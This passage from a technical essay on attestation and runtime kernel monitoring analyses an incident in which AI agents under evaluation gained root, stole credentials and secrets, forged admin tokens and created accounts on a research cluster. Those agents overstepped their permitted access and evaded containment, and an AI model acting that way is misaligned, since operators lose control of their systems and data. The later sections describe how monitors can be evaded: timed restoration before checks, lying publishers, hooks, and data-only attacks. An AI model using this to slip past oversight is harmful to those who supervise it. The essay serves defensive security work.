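Among the nodes that pass, the share with an altered bootloader falls from 1% to about 0.001%. The share with an altered kernel in memory rises slightly, from 1.00% to 1.01%, because the check has removed other nodes from the total. The rates are invented, but the ratio is 1 as long as a later compromise doesn't affect a node's chance of passing.

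In practice the ratio may be a little above 1. An attack can crash a node or stop it from answering the verifier, and a careless intruder may restart it with an altered kernel. If 5% of compromised nodes failed the check for these reasons, the ratio would be about 1.05, which is still very weak evidence.

Asking for quotes more often does not help detect a change in memory. A verifier that checks every 10 minutes collects 4,320 quotes in 30 days, but each has a ratio of about 1 for such a change, and multiplying 1 by itself 4,320 times still gives 1. Even for the bootloader, the ratio of 980 counts only once, because later quotes repeat the same values from the same boot. Frequent checks do let the verifier detect sooner that a node has stopped answering or has restarted with different software.

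The time since a node booted matters more than the time since its TPM signed the quote. If a sound node has a 0.1% chance each day of being compromised by a workload, the chance that it has been compromised is 0.1% one day after booting and about 3% (1 − 0.999³⁰) after 30 days, even if the TPM signed the quote a second ago. Detecting such a compromise requires evidence that the compromise would change, such as an alert about unusual behaviour or a check of the kernel's memory while it runs.

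### The events of 19 July 2026

The agents that substituted a container image in OpenAI's cache were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. On 19 July, agents in the same evaluation took over part of the cluster it was running on.

According to OpenAI, the agents noticed that their machine's Linux kernel had a publicly known flaw, CVE-2026-53362, and adapted an existing exploit to become root on the worker node, outside their container. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* on the flaw dates its first public demonstration to 4 July, 15 days earlier.

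| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual API calls |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root on a worker node |
| 16:35 | A privileged container tries and fails to attach a copy of a node's disk; a second one soon succeeds |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on Artifactory, the server that supplied software packages and container images |
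| 17:37 | Responders start stopping the tests |

OpenAI describes two separate runs that day. Agents in one used the kernel flaw, and agents in the other, which ran a different model, forged an administrator token for Artifactory. Agents gained administrator rights over the Kubernetes cluster and used them to create a privileged container, but the account doesn't make clear which run led to those rights.

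OpenAI's technical report does not mention remote attestation, secure boot or TPMs, so we can't tell from it whether the company checked how these nodes had booted, and we can only infer what a check would have shown. If the worker node had used measured boot and OpenAI had approved its kernel, quotes taken at 15:50 and 16:10 would have contained the same boot measurements, and the verifier would have passed the node both before and after the agents became root. The alert at 12:03 came from a tool that monitored what software was doing rather than what a machine had loaded.

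### What the boot record would have missed

OpenAI's account gives no indication that anyone had replaced the node's kernel. The node was apparently running the kernel OpenAI intended, so a match with the reference value would have been correct. Premise 5, that the intended software does isolate, was already false when the node started, and the agents did not need to tamper with the boot to exploit this.

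The privileged container removed isolation through a feature that worked as its developers intended. When a Kubernetes administrator requests a container with access to the host's disk and processes, the node's software creates it, and every measured byte stays the same. Even a list of the files the node has used might contain nothing unfamiliar if the container came from an approved image.

Operators can't forbid all privileged containers, because some storage and monitoring software needs them. They can restrict who may create these containers, but an attacker with full administrator rights may be able to lift that restriction. A limit that the node itself enforces, such as the one-way privilege switch in dstack-capsule, is harder to undo from the control software.

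Stolen signing keys caused a third problem. On 13 July, agents broke into Artifactory and took the key that signed its administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents in another run found key material and token-forging code that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the cache, and they forged a new administrator token that Artifactory accepted. As OpenAI points out, agents that could create new credentials at will did not need to leave a program running on the server. If OpenAI had reinstalled that server perfectly but kept the same key, the server would have passed a boot check and still accepted a forged token.

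### How often such flaws appear

As of 12 July 2026, UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* had nine entries, dated from 18 May to 7 July. All nine had public exploit code and a patch. Attackers were already using two of them, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll. Another, Januscape, is in KVM, Linux's hypervisor.

The tracker's dates can be later than the first disclosure. Copy Fail, for example, became public on 29 April, but the tracker lists it under 18 May. Counting from the April disclosure, the nine entries cover 69 days, or about one every eight days. Many nodes would be unaffected by some of these flaws, since several are in optional components such as the tools for Windows file sharing. If only a quarter affected a particular node, that would still be roughly one new flaw a month. The tracker did not yet include CVE-2026-53362.

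*Organizations Warned of 3 Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added three Linux kernel flaws to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an October flaw that Anthropic says it exploited to run commands as root on servers that use a particular network feature.

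The total number of published kernel flaws is far higher, but most matter little to a given operator. Sultan Alsawaf, a kernel developer at the Linux distributor CIQ, used Anthropic's Claude models to sort all 481 that appeared between 1 and 23 July, at a cost of about $192. Alsawaf (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, concluded that none was an emergency for the whole industry, although a few were urgent for particular systems.

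That triage put CVE-2026-53362 among the flaws that did not need urgent patching, partly because Linux's developers had already fixed it. Agents had used it at OpenAI four days earlier, on a node without the fix. On the day of Alsawaf's message, UW–Madison also knew of no attacks that used the flaw. CISA added it to the list of exploited flaws on 27 August, according to Knox Systems' *CVE-2026-53362*. That was 39 days after agents used it at OpenAI. An operator who waits for proof of attacks before updating may wait too long.

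### What the usual remedies remove

After a compromise, an operator can restart the node, install a fixed kernel, *reimage* the node by rewriting its disk from a clean copy, or replace its keys. Each removes different things:

| What the attacker has | Restart | Fixed kernel and restart | Reimage | New keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered code in memory | Gone | Gone | Gone | Still there |
| Altered files on a writable disk | Still there | Still there | Gone | Still there |
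| A kernel flaw to use again | Still there | Gone | Still there if the image has the old kernel | Still there |
| An administrator account on the cluster | Still there | Still there | Still there | Still there, unless it depends on an old key |
| A copied signing key | Still works | Still works | Still works | Useless |
| Altered firmware in the management controller | Still there | Still there | Still there | Still there |

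### Restarting often

A restart clears the node's memory and loads the kernel again from disk. Suppose the operator restarts the node every 30 days, and an attacker is equally likely to compromise it at any time in between. If the compromise happens on day t and exists only in memory, it lasts for the remaining 30 − t days. The average is

`(1/30) × ∫₀³⁰ (30 − t) dt = 15 days`

Daily restarts reduce this to 12 hours. They also make a clean quote more useful, because the evidence of what the node loaded is more recent and less has had time to change.

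An attacker can do a lot in 12 hours. At OpenAI, 36 minutes passed between root access on the worker node and the first privileged container. A daily restart at a random time would have had only a 2.5% chance of falling in that period (36 of 1,440 minutes). A restart also would not have protected the 956 secrets, which the agents had read before they became root on the node.

A restart also leaves the kernel flaw in place. If an attacker breaks in again an hour after each daily restart, the node is compromised for 23 hours out of 24. The 15-day average is valid only if the attacker doesn't return, which is a reasonable assumption for a single malicious job that has ended but not for someone with a permanent account.

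Altered software might also fake a restart, so the operator should trigger the restart from outside the host, through the power controls, and check that the reset count in the next quote has gone up.

Frequent restarts are disruptive on AI clusters because a training job that spans hundreds of nodes may have to stop and resume from saved progress. Restarting a node between jobs is less disruptive, and it also prevents one job's changes to the kernel in memory from affecting the next.

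### Refusing outdated kernels

Boot measurements are good evidence of which kernel a node booted, so a verifier can use them to reject any node that booted a kernel with a known flaw. They also provide indirect evidence about later compromise by showing which nodes were exposed to the flaw.

Suppose half of a cluster's 10,000 nodes run a flawed kernel. Attackers have compromised 1% of those nodes (50) and 0.1% of the others (5), or 0.55% of the cluster. If the verifier rejects the flawed kernel, only 0.1% of the nodes that pass are compromised, and an uncompromised node is about 5.5 times as likely to pass as a compromised one (the likelihood ratio). The verifier has separated the nodes that were easier to attack from the rest without detecting any break-ins, and it can't identify the five compromised nodes that pass.

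This rule might have stopped the agents from using CVE-2026-53362. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) gives 4 July as the release date of the kernel versions that UW–Madison lists as fixed, which it lists as the fix for Januscape too. If OpenAI had given nodes two weeks to update and then refused the old kernel, it would have taken this node out of use the day before the attack. That assumes the node's Linux distribution had released the fix by then.

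Sometimes operators cannot require a patched kernel because none is available yet. The public exploit for Januscape appeared on 6 July, before Talos Linux, a distribution for Kubernetes nodes, had released an image with the fix. Cozystack, whose software runs on Talos, warned that every current version was vulnerable. An operator who refused all vulnerable kernels would have had to shut down every Talos node. In October, six more Linux flaws became public. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* that one of them had a working root exploit before Linux's developers had merged a fix.

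An operator in this position can often block the attack temporarily by changing a setting. For CVE-2026-53362, UW–Madison suggests disabling a feature that lets ordinary users create their own namespaces. An administrator can do this while the kernel is running, so the boot record doesn't show whether the setting is in force. *Live patching*, which repairs a running kernel without a restart, doesn't change the boot measurements either, and neither does sabotaging a running kernel.

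A rule based on version numbers can also reject safe kernels, because distributions often add a fix to an older version instead of moving to a newer one. Checking against a list of the exact builds that contain the fix avoids this mistake.

### Reimaging and replacing keys

Reimaging removes malicious files that would survive a restart. OpenAI reimaged the worker nodes it knew the agents had compromised and started rebuilding the whole cluster, including its managed Kubernetes environment, database and storage. The larger rebuild made sense because agents with administrator rights could have changed machines that investigators had not yet identified as compromised.

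This remedy is limited because a clean copy of software still contains the software's own flaws, as an earlier rebuild showed. After agents took over Artifactory in late June, OpenAI put a rebuilt server into use on 6 July, removed a shared credential from new workloads and blocked the weakness it had found. By 8 July, agents were again reaching the internet through the server by exploiting a different, previously unknown flaw.

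A clean node can also rejoin a cluster that the attacker still controls. If the attacker has a Kubernetes administrator account, the clean node will accept that account's request for a privileged container. Responders at OpenAI therefore had to remove things that were not on any one node's disk. In the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six containers or groups of containers that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts.

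Issuing new keys stops a thief from using copied credentials only if services stop accepting the old ones. Many services accept both for a while to give legitimate users time to switch, and the thief can keep using the old keys during that period. Some credentials also last a long time by default. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens from Artifactory that were valid for a year.

If the operator replaces keys while the attacker still has root on a node that receives them, the attacker can copy the new keys. A safer sequence is to disconnect the affected machines, reimage them with a patched kernel, replace the keys and then reconnect the machines. The operator should revoke the old keys as soon as the machines are disconnected, even if this interrupts other jobs.

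The operator can limit how long a compromise helps an attacker by keeping signing keys in a separate security chip or service that signs requests without releasing the keys. An attacker who takes over the server can still request signatures, but only until the operator disconnects the server. Tokens signed before then stay valid until they expire or the operator revokes them.

### Moving workloads into microVMs

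After the incident, OpenAI required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM. This is a strong response to the flaw the agents used. According to the scoring notes in its official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-53362*, the flaw does not let an attacker escape from a virtual machine. An agent that exploited it inside a microVM would probably have become root only in its own guest.

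MicroVMs don't stop agents from getting out over the network, however. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents gained root in the virtual machine that contained their test sandbox. OpenAI doesn't report that either broke out of that virtual machine. One tried to connect to the internet and, when network controls blocked it, got out through Artifactory. Vercel, a cloud company that runs AI agents in Firecracker microVMs, said in announcing a $1 million hacking challenge that agents don't need to cross the virtual machine's boundary if the operator has overlooked a single network path.

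Flaws in the host can also defeat the boundary itself. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) on Januscape warns that an attacker with root in a guest could run commands on the host, and dates the flaw back 16 years. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, reports that the flaw affects nested virtualization, in which a virtual machine runs other virtual machines, and that the published exploit crashes the host. Hosts that don't offer nested virtualization to their guests should be less exposed.

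Besides exposing the host's memory, the network flaw of October 2026, named PwnEscape, let researchers run code as root on the host from inside a Firecracker microVM, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. The researchers had started Firecracker as root and without its *jailer*, a companion program that limits the damage if an attacker takes over the monitor, so the test doesn't reflect a recommended installation. Amazon Web Services said the flaw did not affect its own services. Operators of other affected hosts had to install a fixed host kernel and restart, because no change inside a guest could fix the flaw. Linux's developers merged the fix on 14 October, according to Cybernews, but Ubuntu and SUSE were still preparing their fixes at the end of the month.

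Confidential VMs had a similar problem. One of the 481 flaws that Alsawaf sorted could let a malicious guest under AMD's SEV-SNP take control of the host. He called it urgent for anyone who runs untrusted SEV-SNP guests.

The choice of product also matters. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found clear architectural differences between microVMs and containers, but no clear ones among products of the same type. If a workload in any of these products takes over the host's kernel, the host's boot record doesn't change, so a clean quote from the host is as uninformative as it was for containers.

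In its longer-term plan, OpenAI assumes that a workload, service or whole node may be compromised. The plan adds two independent layers of network controls, so an attacker who controls a node can reach few other systems, and more sensors on the hosts to detect workloads that gain privileges they shouldn't have.

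## Measuring a kernel while it runs

*Runtime measurement* checks code and data in memory while the system is running. It can support premise 4, that the node is still running what it loaded. A program, called the *examiner* here, reads the kernel's memory and compares it with expected values. The reliability of the result depends on where the examiner runs, when it reads the memory and what it compares.

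### What the examiner compares

Most of a kernel's code stays the same after boot, so an examiner can hash it and compare the hash with one calculated from the kernel file. The examiner also has to check the tables that tell the kernel which code to run.

When a program asks for a list of the files in a directory, the kernel looks up the request in the *system call table*, which holds the address of the function that handles it. A *rootkit*, malicious software that hides inside a kernel, can replace that address with the address of its own function. The new function calls the original one and removes the attacker's files from the result. Ordinary tools on the node then get the shortened list, but an examiner that reads the table directly can find the changed address.

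Linux loads its kernel at a random address on each boot, which complicates the comparison. If the kernel starts at address 5,000 and two functions are 120 and 340 further on, the table contains 5,120 and 5,340. If it starts at 8,000 on the next boot, the table contains 8,120 and 8,340, so the table's hash differs even though nobody has tampered with it. The examiner can subtract the starting address before hashing, but then it needs a starting address that the attacker can't falsify. It can instead record the hash at boot, but this misses any change an attacker made before then.

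The draft MITRE framework by Spina and colleagues lists most of the following checks:

| What the examiner checks | What it compares with | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code | A hash from the kernel file | Altered instructions |
| System call table | A hash recorded at boot | Redirected requests from programs |
| Interrupt table, which lists the functions that handle hardware events and errors | A reference hash | Redirected interrupts |
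| Loaded modules | A list of approved modules | An unauthorised module |
| Hooks, which attach extra code to kernel functions | A list of the hooks that the operator's tools use | Code that an attacker has attached |
| Relations between data structures | Rules that should always hold | Hidden processes and altered pointers |

Linux lets administrators attach code to kernel functions for tracing. An attacker can use the same features to add hooks, which are easy to miss because they don't change either table or the list of modules. The framework requires disclosure if a product doesn't check for them.

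### Where the examiner can run

The simplest place to run measurement code is inside the kernel it checks. This catches careless attackers, but an attacker who controls the kernel can change what the code reads, change the code itself, or send a clean report in its place. *00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) rejects existing forensic tools that run inside a VM for this reason.

A hypervisor can examine a guest virtual machine from outside by reading its memory and registers, and can pause it during a check. An attacker who controls only the guest's kernel can't alter the checking code. But on the example node, the hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. Checking code in KVM can examine the guests but can't independently check the host kernel that isolates them. Checking that kernel independently would take a separate hypervisor beneath it.

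Confidential VMs block this method, because the processor stops the hypervisor from reading the guest's memory. Schwarz and Rossow instead put the examiner inside the VM, in a layer that the guest's kernel can't reach. AMD's SEV-SNP provides four privilege layers, called VMPL0 to VMPL3. The examiner runs in VMPL0, which has access to all the VM's memory, and the guest's operating system runs in a less privileged layer.

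Their prototype builds on AMD's Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), a small program that runs in VMPL0, the most privileged layer of the guest. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a compromised guest kernel can't read or modify this module. *PS-UIE* (2026) reports that existing systems use it to provide virtual TPMs and protect the kernel's integrity. Some simpler setups lack this separation because the guest's operating system itself runs in VMPL0, so a kernel exploit gives the attacker control of that layer.

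Arm's design has no such layers inside a VM. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts the examiner in the Realm Management Monitor, the trusted software that manages Arm's confidential VMs. The examiner uses a processor register to locate the kernel's data, so it doesn't depend on an address that someone else supplies. Neither prototype would run on the example node's Intel processors, and both examine a guest's kernel rather than the host's.

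A DPU, which is a separate computer from the host, could examine the host's kernel by reading the host's memory through DMA. It would keep running even if an attacker controlled that kernel.

The attacker could still control what the DPU reads. *In-Network Memory Access* (2025) describes NVIDIA's DMA tools for the older BlueField-2 card. Developers using these tools register areas of memory before transferring data. If the host's software registers the areas, an attacker in the kernel can register a clean copy instead. The kernel also controls the IOMMU, which can redirect the DPU's reads.

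A DPU can't read the processor's registers either, so it may check the wrong copy of a table. Suppose the original system call table is at address 4,000. An attacker copies it to 9,000, changes one entry and makes the processor use the copy. The DPU reads address 4,000 and finds nothing wrong. An examiner with access to the registers can follow the same route through memory as the processor and find the altered copy.

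| Examiner's position | What an attacker with control of the checked kernel could falsify | What else has to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the same kernel | The memory contents, the comparison and the report | Nothing outside the kernel can rescue the result |
| Privileged layer of a confidential VM | The kernel's state, by restoring it just before a check | The processor's protection and the privileged software |
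| Hypervisor beneath the kernel | The kernel's state, by restoring it just before a check | The hypervisor |
| DPU | The same, and which memory the DPU reads | The DPU's own firmware and software |

A DPU examiner also needs wide access to the host's memory, so an attacker who takes over the DPU could do more damage. An operator would have to make that access read-only and limit it to the kernel's memory, excluding the jobs' memory.

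### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

Spina and colleagues specify how to turn such checks into a continuing verdict on a confidential VM. Their framework divides the evidence into three layers:

- **Platform:** the processor's attestation report, firmware versions and boot measurements, plus the GPUs' reports where the operator requires them.
- **Image:** the kernel, container images and other software that the machine loaded.
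- **Runtime:** the condition of the running kernel, and the behaviour of programs, including the processes they start and the network connections they open.

The platform and image layers can only pass or fail. The runtime layer can also produce an *alert*, which records unexpected behaviour without cutting the machine off. If any active layer fails, the overall verdict is a failure and the machine loses access to keys. If a layer produces an alert and none fails, the overall verdict is an alert. The framework's recommended response to a failure is a complete redeployment instead of a repair.

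Runtime checks happen every 60 seconds by default, and operators can change this interval. An authorised party should also be able to request an immediate check. If a machine sends no evidence for twice the interval, the framework treats this as a failure.

With the default interval, a machine fails two minutes after its last report if an attacker stops it from reporting. The framework recommends that a machine's identity credentials last no more than two to three intervals, which limits how long an attacker can use them after a failure.

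The framework keeps the raw evidence inside the protected environment, partly for privacy and partly because a check may cover gigabytes of memory. A component called the *appraiser* compares the evidence with the expected values there, and another called the *publisher* sends the results out. A compromised publisher could hide a failure or repeat an old pass, which the framework calls the "lying publisher" problem. It offers three defences:

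1. The publisher forwards signed results and does not have the hardware's signing keys.
2. If the publisher goes silent, the recipient stops trusting the machine.
3. A public, append-only log records the results, so anyone can compare it with what the publisher sent.

The publisher signs each status message with its own key, so a compromised publisher could sign a false pass. To detect this, the recipient would need to check the appraiser's result as well as the publisher's signature. The log helps only if its entries reach it without passing through the compromised publisher. A compromised appraiser is worse, because it could sign a false pass itself. The framework suggests measuring the appraiser's settings, which would reveal altered settings but not altered code in memory.

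The framework has stated limits. A hypervisor can still turn off the VM, unknown leaks through shared hardware may remain, and the building's operator has to prevent physical attacks. The checks don't remove flaws from the workload, and they can miss attacks that change only data.

Two of the organisations behind the draft, Fr0ntierX and Invary, sell products in this field. The draft says high-security AI workloads require the runtime layer, and Invary's *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era* invites customers to discuss how its product implements that layer, so Invary stands to gain from the requirement. The draft doesn't require any particular product, and it makes suppliers disclose the limits of their checks, but it lets them choose from a wide range of techniques. For example, a basic tool inside the kernel could produce runtime evidence every 60 seconds that an attacker in the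 same kernel could falsify each time.

### Measuring from the bottom up

An attacker may corrupt the software that does the checking, so the order of the checks matters. In *Principles of Layered Attestation* (2016), Paul Rowe, who later co-wrote the MITRE draft, proves what an attacker must have done to escape a series of checks that starts with the deepest components.

Suppose the example node has a small hypervisor, X, beneath the host's kernel, K. A file checker, F, runs on K and checks the container runtime, T.

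| Component | What measures it |
|---|---|
| X, the hypervisor | The root of trust, at boot |
| K, the host's kernel | X |
| F, the file checker | X |
| T, the container runtime | F |

F can give a wrong answer if someone has altered F itself, or if K gives it false file contents. Rowe calls K part of F's *context*, the software it needs in order to run correctly. He writes D¹(T) for the components that measure T together with their context, and D²(T) for the result of applying the same rule to everything in D¹(T). Here

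`D¹(T) = {F, K}` and `D²(T) = {X}`

A measurement is *well-supported* if the root of trust makes it, or if an earlier measurement covers every component in the target's D¹. Rowe's theorem then says:

Suppose that a component other than the root of trust makes a well-supported measurement of a target t, and that no measurement in the series detects a corruption. If t is nevertheless corrupt at the moment of that measurement, at least one of these is true:

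1. The attacker corrupted a component in D¹(t) after one of its measurers had checked it and before the measurement of t.
2. The attacker corrupted a component in D²(t) at some time before the measurement of t.

Rowe summarises this as "recent or deep". Suppose X checks K and F at 12:00:00, and F checks T at 12:00:05. To pass, an attacker who has altered T must either corrupt K or F within those five seconds or have already corrupted X, which may require breaking out of the kernel into the hypervisor.

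Reversing the order makes the attack easier. If F checks T at 12:00:00 and X checks K at 12:00:05, the attacker can corrupt K a week earlier and use it to hide the altered T from F. The attacker then has five seconds to restore K before X checks it. Rowe suggests that restoring K quickly may be easier than breaking in quickly.

"Recent" can also mean weeks ago. When X checks K, D¹(K) contains only X, which the root of trust measured at boot. If the node booted three weeks ago, an attacker who corrupted X at any time since then satisfies the first condition. Checking K every minute doesn't shorten that period, so the operator has to restart the node or find another way to measure X.

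The theorem assumes that a sound measurer in a sound context always correctly determines whether its target is corrupt. Rowe acknowledges that real checks are less reliable. A hash can flag a harmless change, and a check that covers only some data structures can miss a harmful one.

The verifier also needs evidence of the order of the measurements. If X and F both extend the same PCR, a corrupted F can add the result that X would have given for a clean kernel, so the register records a check that never took place. Rowe proposes restricting who can extend each register, so that F can't write to the one reserved for X. TPMs have a feature for this, but it distinguishes only five groups of components.

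A similar problem arises if X relies on F to deliver X's result about F. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) shows how a corrupted component can alter evidence about itself in this way. X should sign its result or send it by another route.

### A change that the attacker undoes

Rowe's theorem covers a target that is corrupt at the time of measurement. If the attacker restores the target before then, the measurement is correct and the theorem doesn't apply.

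Suppose an examiner checks the example node's kernel every 60 seconds, and each check is instantaneous. An attacker redirects one entry in the system call table for 6 seconds, then restores it. If the change starts at a random point between checks, the examiner catches it only when the next check is less than 6 seconds away:

`P(caught) = 6 / 60 = 10%`

If a temporary change to the kernel has a 10% chance of being detected and the attacker repeats it ten times at independent random moments, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With measurements 60 seconds apart, a single change lasting 50 milliseconds has a 0.05 / 60 chance of being detected, or about 0.08%.

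An attacker who knows the schedule can be sure of avoiding detection by making a change just after a check and undoing it within 60 seconds. It is unwise to rely on the interval being secret, because the MITRE framework requires the publisher to disclose it so that recipients can judge how fresh the evidence is.

Unpredictable checks remove this advantage. If they come at random, at an average rate of one a minute and with no memory of when the last one took place, the examiner catches a 6-second change with probability

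`1 − e^(−6/60) ≈ 9.5%`

This is slightly below 10%, but it is the same whenever the attacker starts.

The attacker must also get no warning before a check starts. On a confidential VM, a dishonest hypervisor could signal the rootkit to restore the kernel in time. Schwarz and Rossow exclude such cooperation from the attacks they defend against. In RealmEye's periodic mode, the Realm Management Monitor chooses when to check. The hypervisor makes the same call each time the VM resumes, so it can't tell from the call whether a check will run. The interval between checks should still be irregular, because a hypervisor that can measure how long past calls took could otherwise predict the next check.

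A more direct defence is to stop the VM whenever something writes to a monitored page of memory. Qu and colleagues support this, as do Schwarz and Rossow. It could catch a change to the system call table, however brief. It works less well for data that the kernel changes constantly, because each harmless write would also stop the VM.

Real checks also take time. If an examiner reads memory from low to high addresses, malicious code can wait in the upper half while the examiner reads the lower half, then move down before the examiner reaches the upper half. Pausing the VM prevents this, but on AI clusters a pause on one node can delay many others. Suppose 1,000 nodes exchange results once a second and each pauses for 50 milliseconds a minute. If the pauses are spread evenly, about 17 nodes pause every second, so every exchange could be 50 milliseconds late, a 5% slowdown. Pausing all the nodes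 together reduces the slowdown to about 0.08%, but an attacker who detects a pause on one node then knows when the examiner checked the rest.

Published tests give little guidance on the real processing overhead. Qu and colleagues ran RealmEye on Arm's simulator rather than a server, and found that its overhead grew in proportion to the number of basic operations, such as memory reads. RealmEye detected hidden processes and a changed system call table from Diamorphine, a real rootkit. This shows that the method can work, but a test with one known rootkit gives little evidence of the detection rate for others.

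### Data that changes legitimately

A fixed hash cannot verify much of a kernel's memory, because that memory changes during normal operation. The list of processes changes whenever a program starts or stops, and even kernel code can change when an administrator applies a live patch or turns on tracing.

For such data, an examiner can check relations instead of exact values. For example, every process that the kernel schedules should also appear in its list of all processes. If the scheduler has processes 101, 102 and 103 but the list contains only 101 and 103, something may be hiding 102. The examiner has to know how that version of the kernel arranges its data and read both lists at the same moment. Otherwise, a process that starts between the two reads can look hidden.

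Even a low false-alarm rate matters on a large cluster. If 10,000 nodes each run a check every minute, the operator gets 14.4 million results a day. One false alarm per million checks would produce about 14 a day. If each alarm automatically revoked a node's keys, false alarms could interrupt training several times a day.

The MITRE framework lets operators run behavioural checks in a learning mode, in which unexpected events cause alerts but not failures. This gives operators time to correct the rules. Learning mode has the same weakness as trust on first use, because if an attacker is already active during the learning period, their activity can become part of the normal profile.

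Some legitimate security tools attach hooks to kernel functions, so a rule that forbids all hooks would reject nodes that run these tools. The operator needs a list of expected hooks and must update it when the tools change.

### An attack that leaves the kernel's code alone

An attacker may not need to change any code or table. The kernel stores each process's user number in memory, and root's number is 0. An attacker who exploits a flaw that allows one write to kernel memory can change a process's number from 1001, an ordinary user, to 0. The process then has root's powers, but the kernel's code, system call table and list of modules are unchanged. Its record may look like any other root process's, so a check of how data structures relate to each other can miss it too. A flaw that only lets the attacker read memory could leak another job's weights without leaving any change for an examiner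 to find.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that monitors AI agents on shared scientific clusters. It is designed to catch an agent that has valid permissions but is following an attacker's instructions. The operator, or a language model working from the task's description, sets rules for which files, tools and network addresses the agent may use and how much data it may send. Small programs inside each node's kernel record the agent's system calls and send signed evidence to a central verifier, which can have the scheduler slow, suspend or end the job.

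With checks every second, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that Li and colleagues implemented, with a median delay of less than a second. It raised no false alarms on the harmless jobs they tested. In a separate comparison, the rules alone detected 75% of attacks, and adding patterns from known attacks raised the detection rate to 100%. The 75% figure may be a better estimate of the detection rate for attacks that match no known pattern, but the developers chose the attacks used to measure both rates.

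AEGIS assumes that the attacker starts without root access. An agent that gained root through a kernel flaw might turn off the recording programs or send false evidence. An examiner beneath the kernel could check that those programs were still attached and unaltered, but an attacker could falsify the data the programs collect.
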